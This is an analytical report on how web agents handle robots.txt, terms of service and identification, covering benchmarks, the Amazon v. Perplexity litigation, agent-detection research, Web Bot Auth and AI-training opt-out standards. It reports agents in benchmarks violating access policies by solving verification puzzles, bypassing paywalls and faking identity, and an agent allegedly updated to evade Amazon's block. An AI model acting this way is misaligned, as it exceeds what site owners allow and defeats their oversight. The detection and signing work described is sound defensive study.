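### Instructions and technical limits

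Giving a model the text of a rule doesn't always help as much as it did in ScrapeBench. In *EU-Agent-Bench*, Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave agents harmless-sounding requests that they could carry out either lawfully or unlawfully under EU law. The best of seven models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted lawfully in 55.3% of trials. Adding the relevant legislation and an instruction to comply made hardly any difference to that model, the only one tested this way. It was older than the models in ScrapeBench, and legislation is harder to apply than a sentence in a website's terms prohibiting scraping.

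Newer models still break access rules. In *AgentHeal*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, on tasks where something blocked the page the user wanted. They didn't tell the agents about their policy, which prohibited ignoring robots.txt, solving human-verification puzzles, getting around paywalls and faking the agent's identity. On average, agents violated the policy in 11.0% of trials on simulated sites and 17.7% of trials on recorded copies of real ones. Rates on the recorded copies ranged from 6.9% for one of Alibaba's Qwen models to 42.1% for MiniMax's model.

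These rates are much lower than those in ScrapeBench, but they don't show that newer models are better at following robots.txt. Many of the tasks involved other obstacles, such as dead links and login pages, and the policy didn't include terms of service. The paper gives no separate figure for robots.txt. When the researchers spelled out the policy to one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, its violation rate on simulated sites fell only from 11.0% to 8.3%.

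A developer doesn't have to rely on the model's judgment to enforce robots.txt, because ordinary software can read and apply the file. Lightpanda, a browser for automated programs, has an option that checks robots.txt before every request and blocks disallowed ones, including requests for images and scripts from other domains. With the option on, a model can't fetch a disallowed page through that browser even if the user tells it to ignore the rules. The developer has to turn the option on, and it wouldn't help with the 1,024 ScrapeBench sites that prohibit scraping only in their terms.

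## Shopping agents on Amazon and the problem of identification

Amazon also keeps rules for AI agents in its terms of use, where a program that reads only robots.txt would not find them. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) describes two of these rules. Agents must identify themselves, for example in the user-agent string, and they may use only the public parts of the site. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, alleging that the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser broke both rules.

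### How Comet shops

Comet is based on Chromium, the open-source software behind Google Chrome, and people can use it like any other browser. It also has an optional AI agent, the Assistant, which can find and buy products. According to the appeals court's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, and receives instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, so Amazon receives requests only from the customer's own browser, which may be logged in to the customer's account.

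*Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer to Perplexity's chief executive, gives Amazon's version of events. In 2024, Perplexity placed orders for its users through a few Amazon accounts of its own, and agreed to stop when Amazon objected. In August 2025, Amazon noticed that Comet's agent was shopping in customers' accounts while presenting itself as Chrome. Perplexity refused to identify the agent, so Amazon blocked it. Kaba says that Perplexity released a new version within 24 hours to get around the block. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the agent's user-agent string after the block.

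Presenting Comet as Chrome is weaker evidence of concealment than it may seem. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* points out that other Chromium browsers, including Vivaldi and Brave, often send Chrome's user-agent string because some websites turn off features for browsers they don't recognize. But Perplexity could have kept that string for ordinary browsing and added a name whenever the agent took over, much as Google does with Google-Agent. If Perplexity did release an update to defeat the block, that would be much better evidence of intent.

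Perplexity replied that the agent makes purchases on the user's instructions, according to The Decoder's *A court battle over Perplexity's Comet agent*. On this view, a customer who may buy something on Amazon may also have software buy it, and the software needs no separate permission. Perplexity called Amazon's legal threat "bullying", Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Perplexity also accused Amazon of protecting its advertising business, since an agent can ignore Amazon's sponsored products.

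### The injunction and the appeal

Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorization. It asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would stop the agent while the case continued.

On March 9, 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon's request. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". She also found that Amazon had spent well over the $5,000 minimum loss the law requires, including staff time on tools to block Comet. Her order barred the agent from password-protected accounts and told Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data it had collected, Search Engine Journal reports.

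Chesney relied on a Ninth Circuit decision, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Power Ventures ran a site that combined people's contacts from several social networks, and it sent messages through Facebook with its users' consent. The court held in 2016 that this consent was not enough once Facebook had told the company to stop. Amazon had also told Perplexity to stop.

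The injunction never took effect. The Ninth Circuit paused it on the day it was due to start, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). Perplexity argued in its opening brief that an agent told to shop on Amazon acts no differently from a person using a browser, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026).

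On August 4, a three-judge panel vacated the injunction and sent the case back to Chesney's court. Smith wrote that Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers. Under the opinion's reading, accessing a computer means entering it, and on the evidence so far, the customer did that, using the Assistant as a tool. Perplexity did not enter Amazon's computers by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions. The panel rejected Amazon's claim under California's similar law for the same reason. It distinguished *Power Ventures* partly because the court in that case had assumed access without discussing it.

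The panel also noted that the CFAA is mainly a criminal law, so courts should resolve real ambiguities in favor of the accused. If Perplexity were breaking into Amazon's computers, customers who used Comet might be guilty of helping it, and the judges thought Congress was unlikely to have intended that. They also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had said, for example, that the agent might not choose the best price or delivery method, but these customers had chosen to use it.

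The decision is narrower than Perplexity's argument. The panel decided the appeal on access, so it did not need to rule on authorization, and it did not hold that an agent has all of its user's permissions. It left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, or under this one if new evidence showed that the company had more control over the Assistant. Amazon can still set rules for its customers through its terms of service.

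Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the panel's ruling, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On September 10, the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Comet could therefore keep shopping on Amazon while the district court lawsuit continued.

Lawyers and engineers have criticized both sides' reasoning. In the law blog guest post *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) recalls describing Chesney's decision as "shockingly poor". At the appeal hearing, Amazon's lawyer argued that Perplexity must be doing the shopping because the agent stops if its connection to Perplexity is cut. Educated Guesswork answers that Perplexity could put a smaller model on the customer's computer. The agent would then keep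 working without the connection, but Amazon would probably object just as much.

The same post also explains that a browser on a customer's computer could, in principle, fetch pages the customer never asked for if it takes instructions from a company's servers. Amazon could not tell from its own logs whether this had happened.

### Why a browser agent is hard to attribute

The usual methods of attribution work poorly on an agent like Comet's. Its requests come from the customer's home or office address, so an ASN check shows an ordinary internet provider, and a list of Perplexity's own addresses wouldn't help. Its user-agent string is Chrome's. Checking whether a visitor runs a page's scripts can expose a simple fetcher posing as a browser, but a real browser runs them whether a person or an agent is controlling it.

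Logging in helps a shop identify the customer, but not whether the customer or an agent is clicking, because the agent uses the same cookies, the small files that keep a customer logged in. A person may also search for a product and then ask the agent to buy it in the same session. A researcher can give an agent a tagged address to visit, but a shop can't do this with its customers' agents.

Agents that run in a company's cloud are easier to recognize if the company publishes its IP addresses or adds a name to the user-agent string. Attribution therefore depends more on where the browser runs and whether it identifies itself than on how capable the agent is.

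### Robots.txt and the actions of an agent

There is little direct evidence on whether the major browser agents read robots.txt. Google lists Google-Agent as one of its user-triggered fetchers, and it says these generally ignore the file. Chromium doesn't check robots.txt, so the developer of an agent built on it would have to add a check, as Lightpanda's developers did. A paired-page test like Search Engine World's, with a log of requests for robots.txt, would help settle the question for Comet's Assistant and its main rivals.

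Robots.txt gives little guidance about shopping, even to an agent that obeys it perfectly. A site can use it to disallow the address of a checkout page, but not to tell an agent that it may fill a basket and must ask a person before paying. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate file for such rules, agent-permissions.json. A site could use this file to forbid clicks on certain buttons, limit an agent to ten posts an hour, require human confirmation before an agent follows a link, or direct agents to an interface designed for software.

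Marro and colleagues expect many agents to comply if sites give them clear rules, which would let site owners concentrate on blocking the rest. They compare this to major search engines following robots.txt. But a site can block a search engine that breaks the rules under its own name. If the site can't tell an agent from a customer, it won't know which agents to block.

### Recognizing agents by their traffic and behavior

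A website can look for traits that an agent can't easily hide, instead of relying on its name. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested this on a website they built to record visitors in detail. They ran six agents 30 times each: the computer-use agents of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, and the open-source programs AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern. For comparison, they recorded 30 people and 30 sessions from each of three traditional crawlers.

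The agents and people visited seven pages with small tasks, such as submitting an email address, finding a button that appeared only under the mouse pointer, or waiting for a delayed response. The researchers collected four kinds of features:

- **Timing** includes the pauses between requests and the time spent on each page.
- **Connection** covers how the browser sets up encryption, including the order in which it offers encryption methods.
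- **Headers** are the descriptive lines sent with each request, which can contradict one another.
- **Behavior** includes mouse movements, keystrokes, clicks and scrolling, recorded by a script on the page.

Some agents were identifiable from their request headers. AutoGen usually identified itself as Microsoft's Edge browser in one header and as headless Chrome in another. Browser Use sent a combination of headers that a real browser would not produce in 89% of its requests. Skyvern's headers looked much more natural, but it filled in text boxes without any keystrokes.

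Kang and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into groups, on 29 of the 30 runs and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until it had tested every run. The last column below leaves the crawlers out of the count, using the paper's results for each type of visitor:

| Features used | Correct, all visitors | Correct, agents and people only |
|---|---|---|
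| Timing | 85.7% | About 80% |
| Connection | 76.7% | About 67% |
| Headers | 82.0% | About 74% |
| Behavior | Not tested on crawlers | 100% |
| All four | Not tested on crawlers | 100% |

The perfect scores depend on behavior. Timing separated Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT fairly well but was poor at recognizing people. When given only connections or headers, the classifier could hardly tell the three agents apart, and it never correctly identified Gemini. The researchers suggest that the three may share infrastructure. A simpler possible explanation, at least for Claude and Gemini, is that the similar connections come from the researchers' own setup, because developers normally supply the browser when they use these agents' computer-use tools.

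The test pages may also have made it easier to identify agents by their behavior than it would be on other sites. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped the last task in all 30 runs, and the classifier could use its record of which pages a visitor opened to separate these four from the other agents. A shop has no fixed list of pages for visitors to complete. Every agent also received the same instructions, and the researchers did not test the classifier on new versions of the agents or on other websites.

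The classifier also becomes accurate only late in a visit. After three requests, its F1 score, which accounts for both missed visitors and false matches, was only a little over 60%. By then an agent may have read the page the owner wanted to protect. Kang and colleagues suggest putting a less sensitive page first to give the site time to observe the visitor.

Kang and colleagues did not test any of the six agents in the situation Amazon faces, where an agent takes over a customer's everyday browser. Most of the six used headless Chrome and identified it in at least one header. Comet's connection and headers would come from the customer's browser, so Amazon would have to detect it mainly by timing and behavior. The researchers also did not test agents that try to avoid detection. They argue that imitating a person across all four kinds of features would take considerable resources, but leave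 testing this to future work.

### People who look like agents

Shops also need to know how often such a system would mistake a customer for an agent. The classifier recognized all 30 people, but a group that small can't rule out a true error rate of almost 10%. To protect their privacy, participants used a laptop belonging to one of the researchers. The connection and header results for "humans" therefore come from one computer and don't show how the classifier would treat people with other browsers, phones or security software.

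Even a small error rate can affect many people. Suppose a shop gets a million visits a day, 10,000 of them by agents, and its detector catches every agent but wrongly flags 1% of human visits. It would flag 10,000 agent visits and 9,900 human visits, so about half of the flagged visits would be human.

People who use assistive technology may be more likely to be mistaken for agents. Someone who navigates by keyboard or voice may hardly move a mouse, and form-filling software can enter text without keystrokes, as Skyvern did. Kang and colleagues do not report whether any participants used such tools, so their study gives no error rate for this group. Anyone who wants to block agents by behavior should measure that rate first, because the people wrongly blocked may have no other way to use the site.

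### How Web Bot Auth works

An agent that is willing to identify itself can do so much more reliably than by sending a name. Web Bot Auth, a proposal under development at the IETF, lets an operator sign its requests with a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key creates signatures and stays secret, while anyone can use the public key to check them. The process has three steps:

1. The operator publishes its public key in a file on its own domain, such as agent.example.
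2. When the agent requests a page, the operator's software signs the name of the site it is visiting, together with the time and an expiry time. It adds the signature to the request's headers, along with the address where the site can find the public key.
3. The site, or a company such as Cloudflare that handles its traffic, gets the public key and checks that the signature is valid, current and made for this site.

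Suppose the agent signs a request to shop.example at noon, and the signature expires at 12:05. An impostor who copies the user-agent string can't produce the signature. An impostor who captures the signed request can't use it at another shop, because the signature covers the site's name, or at shop.example after 12:05. The shop can prevent reuse before then by refusing to accept the same signature twice.

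OpenAI began signing requests from its browser agent in 2025, and Cloudflare uses such signatures to verify bots. Cloudflare's directory also lists the address of a key file for Perplexity-User. But adoption of signing was still uneven in late 2026, and xAI's fetcher didn't identify itself by name.

A signature is easiest to use when the agent runs on the operator's own servers. If Perplexity put a private key inside every copy of Comet, someone could extract it and sign requests as Comet. Perplexity could avoid this by keeping the key on its servers, which the Assistant already contacts for instructions, and having the browser fetch a signature for each request.

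A valid signature proves that someone with the operator's key signed the request. It doesn't prove that the agent read robots.txt, will follow the site's terms, or is doing what its user wanted. An agent can also sign requests for pages that robots.txt disallows. Signatures still help the site owner, because the operator can no longer blame an impostor and the owner can block that operator without blocking others. The owner can infer very little from a missing signature, because people's browsers don't sign requests either.

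### Which agents shops let in

Operators have little reason to identify their agents if shops then turn them away. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) examines how often that happens. On September 30, 2026, the team visited the home pages of 555 merchant sites with two programs, a simple downloader and a headless browser, which both identified themselves as research probes.

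Both programs could read the home page on 391 sites (70.5%), and neither could on 105 (18.9%). Those 105 include sites that failed to respond as well as sites that refused. The share that neither program could read was 29.2% for retailers and 42.9% for travel sites, though there were only 35 travel sites. The merchants were publicly named clients of two payment companies, so they are not a random sample of online shops.

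Robots.txt had little to do with the refusals. It disallowed the home page for the probes on only four sites, while 119 sites challenged or refused at least one probe by other means. One bot-management service accounted for 61 of those 119. At 63 sites, the server refused the request for robots.txt itself with a 403 or 429 error, which RFC 9309 treats as if the site had no rules.

The researchers also examined four large merchants more closely. Three refused both declared programs at their product or booking pages. An AI assistant operating a person's ordinary browser, with the person approving each step, could read the pages at all three.

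These results suggest that an agent in a customer's browser may get further than one that announces itself, but they don't show that the announcement caused the refusals. The ordinary browser differed from the probes in several other ways, and in the census de Valois-Franklin and colleagues sent no undeclared requests for comparison. The probes also had an unfamiliar name and no cryptographic signature, so a shop that refused them might still admit an agent from OpenAI or Google.

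A better test would send the same browser to shopping sites from the same IP address under three identities: an ordinary Chrome user-agent string, a declared agent name, and that agent name with a valid signature. If shops admitted the signed agent as often as Chrome, operators would lose little by identifying their agents. If shops admitted only Chrome, Perplexity would have a commercial reason to keep identifying its agent as Chrome, whatever the courts decide about access.

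## Opt-outs from AI training

A site owner who asks AI companies not to train on the site has no record of whether they do, because training happens on the companies' own computers, sometimes months after the download. An online shop, by contrast, has a record of an AI agent's visit even if it can't recognize the visitor as an agent.

Disallowing control names such as Google-Extended and Applebot-Extended changes nothing in the origin log, so site owners can't use the log to check whether the opt-out is obeyed. *Google's Illyes* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google describes robots.txt as covering crawling, not how anyone uses the content.

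Google-Extended also combines permission to train future Gemini models with permission for grounding, which means giving the model pages from Google's search index while it answers a question (Sasson 2026, *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*). An owner can test the grounding permission by putting a secret code on a disallowed page and asking Gemini for it, much as Chen and colleagues did with their test pages.

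Training is much harder to test this way. An owner could plant an invented sentence on a page, disallow Google-Extended, and ask a later Gemini model to complete the sentence with its web access turned off. A correct answer would be good evidence that the model was trained on the page, if nobody had copied the sentence elsewhere. A wrong answer would be almost no evidence that the page was left out, because models can reproduce only a small part of their training data, and rarely text they have seen once.

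Fox points out that an opt-out affects only future training, since a finished model keeps what it has learned. If a model reproduces the sentence, the owner also has to show that the company collected it after the opt-out.

### Consent signals in a public dataset

Researchers can see more when a dataset's creators publish its contents. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) examines CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion image addresses with captions, drawn from Common Crawl's archive. CommonPool doesn't include the images, so anyone who wants to train on them has to download each one from its original address.

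The researchers worked with two subsets that had English captions. In the smaller one, they could still download 4.8 million images. They searched the captions and any text visible in the images for copyright notices, and checked whether each file's metadata had a copyright entry:

| Signal | Samples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Notice in the caption | 10,585 | 0.22% |
| Notice in the image's visible text | 4,307 | 0.09% |
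| Copyright entry in the metadata | 108,951 | 2.27% |
| At least one of these | 123,096 | 2.56% |

The larger subset had almost the same share, 2.55%, from which Lee and colleagues estimate that about 122 million English samples in the full dataset carry such a signal. The first three counts add up to only 747 more than the total, so very few samples had more than one signal. A developer who searched only the captions would have found fewer than one in eleven of the marked samples.

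Watermarks were more common. The researchers checked 955 random images by eye and found watermarks on 106 (11.1%), so the share in the whole dataset is probably between 9% and 13%. The best of four software detectors found about 59% of the watermarked images, and almost half of the images it flagged had no watermark. A developer could not have relied on these tools to exclude watermarked images.

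None of these signals is necessarily an objection to AI training. A copyright notice identifies an owner, who may or may not object, and many people who object never add one. The 122 million samples are better evidence that ownership claims appear in several different places than that 122 million owners refused to allow training.

Lee and colleagues also read the terms of service of the 50 domains that supplied the most images, which account for about 45% of the samples. Around 60% of those domains' images came from hosts whose terms prohibit scraping, but only 3.2% came from hosts whose terms unconditionally prohibit both scraping and AI use.

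Images are often hosted somewhere other than the website where they appeared. Content delivery networks, which store copies of files for other companies' sites, held 27.1% of these images, and website hosting services held another 18.6%. The terms of a host such as Amazon's cloud reveal little about what a photographer wanted. CommonPool doesn't record the page that displayed each image, so the researchers couldn't check that page's terms instead.

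In a position paper for a 2024 workshop, OpenAI called robots.txt "an incomplete solution" because many creators don't control the websites where their work appears.

### Opt-outs before and after collection

The researchers also downloaded the hosts' current robots.txt files. They could check rules for 1,126,876 samples in the smaller subset:

| Name in robots.txt | Samples whose host uses the name | Of these, fully disallowed | Fully disallowed, share of all samples checked |
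|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | 578,498 | 93.1% | 47.8% |
| CCBot | 353,324 | 88.8% | 27.9% |
| Bytespider | 301,344 | 87.0% | 23.3% |
| ClaudeBot | 224,200 | 100.0% | 19.9% |
| Asterisk (all other bots) | 475,139 | 3.9% | 1.7% |

Lee and colleagues report the percentages in the third column, which leave out hosts that never mention the bot. The last column divides by all the samples checked, which better shows how much of the collection the bans cover. A few large hosts may account for most of that coverage. Files that name ClaudeBot cover 224,200 samples and files that name Google's image crawler cover 224,268, so the same host probably supplied nearly all the samples in both groups.

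Most of these bans don't show whether CommonPool's creators ignored anyone's wishes. CommonPool appeared in April 2023 and OpenAI announced GPTBot that August, so the rules for GPTBot must be newer than the collection. But any copyright notices in the captions were there from the start, because the captions are part of the released dataset. Notices and watermarks in the images were also there from the start, unless an owner has since replaced the file. The terms of service may have changed too, and the researchers read only the current versions.

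CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, is the doubtful case because it is older than CommonPool and Common Crawl says it follows robots.txt. Lee and colleagues suggest that site owners disallowed it after Common Crawl had archived their pages, but they didn't test this. Another explanation is that CCBot visited only the page that displayed the image, and the image itself was on a different host. CCBot would then have followed robots.txt even if the image's host had always disallowed it. Archived copies of robots.txt, like those Cui and colleagues used, could show which explanation is right.

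The study gives good evidence that the dataset's creators included images with visible ownership claims, but no evidence that a crawler disobeyed robots.txt to collect them.

Later bans still matter because everyone who downloads the images sends new requests to the hosts. People had downloaded CommonPool's index more than two million times by July 2025. But the usual download tool doesn't use an AI crawler's name, so only the rules for unnamed crawlers (`User-agent: *`) apply to it, and those rarely block the whole site. A developer can therefore train on images from a host that bans GPTBot, CCBot and ClaudeBot, often without breaking any rule in the host's robots.txt.

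### How fast restrictions spread

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) audited 14,000 domains that supplied text for three datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. According to the summary in *terms.txt*, robots.txt restrictions on AI crawlers were almost nonexistent in April 2023. A year later, they covered more than 5% of the datasets' tokens (the word fragments in which developers measure text) and more than a quarter of the tokens from the most actively maintained domains.

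Terms of service restricted 45% of C4, far more than robots.txt did, and the two often conflicted. Even if every site with a robots.txt ban also had restrictive terms, about 40% of C4 came from sites that restricted use in their terms but not in robots.txt. In ScrapeBench's 2026 sample, the two still conflicted on 1,125 of 1,895 sites (59%), with one prohibiting scraping and the other not, though the researchers defined prohibition broadly.

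Like the CommonPool bans, Longpre and colleagues' figures don't show that anyone ignored an owner's objection when the data was collected. C4 comes from a 2019 crawl, so a rule added in 2024 shows only that the owner objects now. The researchers also warned that publishers who react to commercial crawlers end up blocking archives and academic researchers too, because robots.txt can't separate crawlers by purpose.

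Andrews reports in *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*, an article for Zyte, that by 2026, 12.7% of 11,100 popular sites named at least one AI crawler in a Disallow rule. Among newspapers, the share was 64%. GPTBot appeared in such rules on 8.4% of the sites and Google-Extended on 5.6%.

Andrews reaches "four in 10" by adding to the 12.7% another 27.2% of sites that disallow all bots through the asterisk group. He acknowledges that some of those rules may be a decade older than the argument about AI, so the 12.7% is the better measure of deliberate objection. That figure also depends heavily on which sites are counted. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news media standards body IPTC, reports that 41.3% of the sites in its own sample disallow CCBot.

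### A shared opt-out for 2027

Nearly two years ago, the IETF started its AI Preferences working group to give sites a common way to state how AI companies may use their content. The IETF argues that these preferences should be about the purpose of the processing, such as training a model, because search, translation and accessibility software now uses AI throughout.

The working group has adopted two drafts. One defines the purposes a preference can cover, and the other, *AI Preference Attachment* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026), specifies how to attach a preference to a page. An owner can object to training without blocking the download by writing "Content-Usage: train-ai=n" in robots.txt or sending it as a header with the page. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) reports that the group has nearly agreed on what "AI training" means, and mostly on "search", but is still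 arguing about the use of pages in AI answers.

Content-Usage is a new kind of line, and many existing crawlers would skip it. Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, found a way around this. Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, submitted his draft on October 30, 2026. It uses ordinary robots.txt rules under a name that stands for a purpose instead of a crawler:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
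Disallow: /members/

User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/
```

In this invented file, the first group lets GPTBot fetch anything outside /members/. The second group records an objection to training on everything except the pages under /press/. The usual matching rules apply, except that the asterisk group never counts as a training preference. A file without the new group sets no training preference, even if it disallows every AI crawler by name. All the bans that Longpre and colleagues, Lee and colleagues and Zyte counted would therefore have no effect under this signal, although companies can still honor them separately.

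Four companies have said they will follow it:

| Company | Start | What the opt-out covers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | February 1, 2027 | Training, with a separate setting for grounding |
| Google | Early 2027 | Training and Gemini grounding, as if the site disallowed Google-Extended |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | "Foundational generative AI training" |
| Anthropic | Work has begun, no date | AI training |

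The dates come from Rijo's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (2026). The same two lines will thus have different effects at Google and Microsoft. A publisher who objects only to training will also drop out of grounded Gemini answers, but can stay in Microsoft's. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* doesn't define "foundational", so it is unclear whether later, narrower training counts. Sasson notes that OpenAI also hasn't explained which rule takes precedence if the shared signal conflicts with a GPTBot rule.

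Microsoft will stop treating two older tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as opt-outs on March 1, 2027. Once it detects either of its new preferences anywhere on a site, it will ignore the old tags on every page of that site, so an owner who adds the new preferences to only a few pages at first may lose protection on the rest.

The draft has no formal standing at the IETF, where anyone can submit one, but Cooper thinks adoption by the four largest search and AI providers might make it a standard in practice. She regrets that it has no equivalent for search, because Google and Microsoft, which run almost the entire search market, could have let sites allow search but refuse training in the same place.

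For site owners, the gain is mostly convenience, because one rule replaces a growing list of crawler names and will also cover the companies' future crawlers. GPTBot and ClaudeBot already stayed away when a site disallowed everything. The rule doesn't cover the companies that cause the most trouble, such as ByteDance, which is not among the four and whose Bytespider ignored robots.txt in two experiments.

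Compliance with the shared signal is also harder to check than compliance with the rules it might replace. An owner who disallows GPTBot can check the server log to see whether it stops fetching pages. A crawler that respects the shared signal may still fetch pages, and the owner has to trust its operator not to train on them. Sasson advises keeping the rules for individual crawlers until the companies support the shared signal, but owners who want evidence of compliance have a reason to keep those rules after that.

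### Other proposals and what they would reveal

*Defining Machine Readability for Usage Preferences and Policy Expression* (Vaughan, 2026) treats verifiability as separate from whether software can read and interpret a preference. The other proposals differ mainly in this respect.

Cloudflare's Content Signals are extra lines in robots.txt that state how a company may use a page after fetching it. A newer version has three levels of use: immediate, reference and full. Cloudflare can withdraw an abuser's verified status only if it finds out about the abuse. Search Engine Roundtable, citing John Mueller, reports that Google does not follow Content Signals yet. Cloudflare has since introduced a tool, described in its *Say it once*, that writes site owners' choices about training and search into robots.txt but does not check whether companies follow them.

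Marro and colleagues propose permission manifests, agent-permissions.json files that set rules for agents but leave training to other signals. Some violations can be detected in the site's own server logs, such as an agent exceeding a limit on posts. One example manifest includes an instruction to add "_bot" to the username of any account an agent creates, which would make agents that comply easy to recognize. A site still couldn't see whether a person had approved an agent's click. Marro and colleagues expect compliance mainly where agents and site owners share the same interests.

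The terms.txt proposal goes furthest, as it would let a site allow, refuse or charge for each purpose on each path. For example, a site could charge $0.002 per request for training on its articles and refuse training on its premium pages. The crawler signs its request together with the purpose it declares. The server checks both against the file, then sends the page with a signed receipt, asks for payment, or refuses. Chowdhury has built a working prototype that adds less than a millisecond to each request. So far it is one researcher's proposal, and it can't force a crawler to sign.

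Under terms.txt, a site would know who requested a page and for what stated purpose, and could refuse a request that truthfully gave training as its purpose. If a company declared "search" and then trained on the page, the site would have a signed statement, but could show it was false only if someone discovered the training. Chowdhury says the protocol cannot detect or prevent such training, and leaves that to contracts.

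So none of these proposals would show site owners when a company had trained on their content despite an opt-out. Companies could make this visible by disclosing what they train on. Lee and colleagues could study CommonPool because its creators published its list of web addresses. If OpenAI or Google gave an auditor a similar list, with the date of each download, the auditor could compare it with archived robots.txt files from the same dates. Receipts from terms.txt would help show whether the list was complete, because each site would have a signed record of what the company had collected.

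## What courts and the EU require

If a site owner can't tell whether a company trained on a page, the owner can sue and demand the company's records. How far the lawsuit gets depends partly on the legal force of robots.txt, which differs between the United States and the European Union. In December 2025, a US judge ruled that ignoring the file does not violate the federal law against circumventing digital locks. In the EU, the file can determine whether a company had the right to copy the page.

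### The Ziff Davis ruling

Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, Mashable and the games site IGN, is suing OpenAI in New York for using its articles to train the models behind ChatGPT. It says that its robots.txt files disallowed GPTBot and that GPTBot scraped the sites anyway. Ziff Davis argued that this scraping violated section 1201(a) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which prohibits bypassing access controls on copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD.

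A plaintiff has to show that a technological measure "effectively controls access" to the work and that the defendant circumvented it. Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, sets out the statutory test for each. A measure effectively controls access if, in its ordinary operation, a visitor must apply information, a process or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. A password prompt is one example. Circumventing a measure means descrambling or decrypting a work, or otherwise avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the measure, without the owner's authority.

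Judge Sidney Stein dismissed the claim on December 15, 2025, because it failed both parts of the test. Goldman's *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?* quotes his comparison of robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass", which does not control access to a lawn. A crawler needs no password or other information to fetch a disallowed page. Stein added that disregarding an instruction is not circumvention. His view of the file is close to the one in RFC 9309.

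Ziff Davis then tried to amend its complaint. It alleged that OpenAI had encouraged site owners to use robots.txt, that OpenAI employees had found that compliance hindered their work, and that the company had reconfigured GPTBot to bypass the file. Ziff Davis also argued that reputable crawlers obey robots.txt by default, so a company has to act deliberately to bypass a ban.

On December 18, Stein assumed that all of this was true and still rejected the amendment as futile. He reasoned that robots.txt has no effect on a crawler until a developer chooses to make the crawler read and follow it. Therefore, neither better measurements nor an internal email proving that OpenAI had switched off compliance would have helped Ziff Davis.

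No court has tested the allegation about GPTBot. GPTBot obeyed complete bans in the San Diego and Chicago test and in the Duke experiment, but OpenAI could have configured it differently at other times.

According to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026), Stein let Ziff Davis pursue other claims, including contributory copyright infringement, which means helping others to infringe. He also let it pursue claims that OpenAI removed copyright information from articles and distributed them without it, but dismissed part of a trademark claim. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein rejects Ziff Davis DMCA claim based on OpenAI's alleged circumvention* (2025) reports that he put the dispute over newer models, including GPT-5, on hold.

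Ziff Davis would normally have to wait until the whole case ends to appeal the loss of one claim, and Law360's *Ziff Davis, Inc. et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al* lists no appeal. In June 2026, OpenAI challenged one of the surviving theories, contributory infringement, arguing that the Supreme Court's recent decision in *Cox v. Sony* bars such a claim by four news companies.

Stein's ruling covers only section 1201, and other judges don't have to follow it. Goldman found only 17 US decisions that mention robots.txt or robot exclusion, and he thinks it is still unclear whether crawlers have any legal obligation to honor the file. Robots.txt might matter under the federal anti-hacking law or in a claim for trespass to chattels (interference with someone's property, here a server). The Ninth Circuit left that question open in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, which it decided based on who had accessed Amazon's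 computers. But Goldman says that if he were a scraper, he would cite Stein's lawn sign comparison against anti-hacking and trespass claims too.

### Active blocking as a lock

Two rulings from July 2026 concern SearchGuard, which Google uses to protect its search results. Unlike robots.txt, SearchGuard blocks access until a browser or a person passes its challenges. Google and Reddit each sued the scraping company SerpApi for getting around it.

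PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in California dismissed all of Google's claims on July 20 but gave it 21 days to revise some of them. She found that SearchGuard did not protect copyrighted work in the way the DMCA requires.

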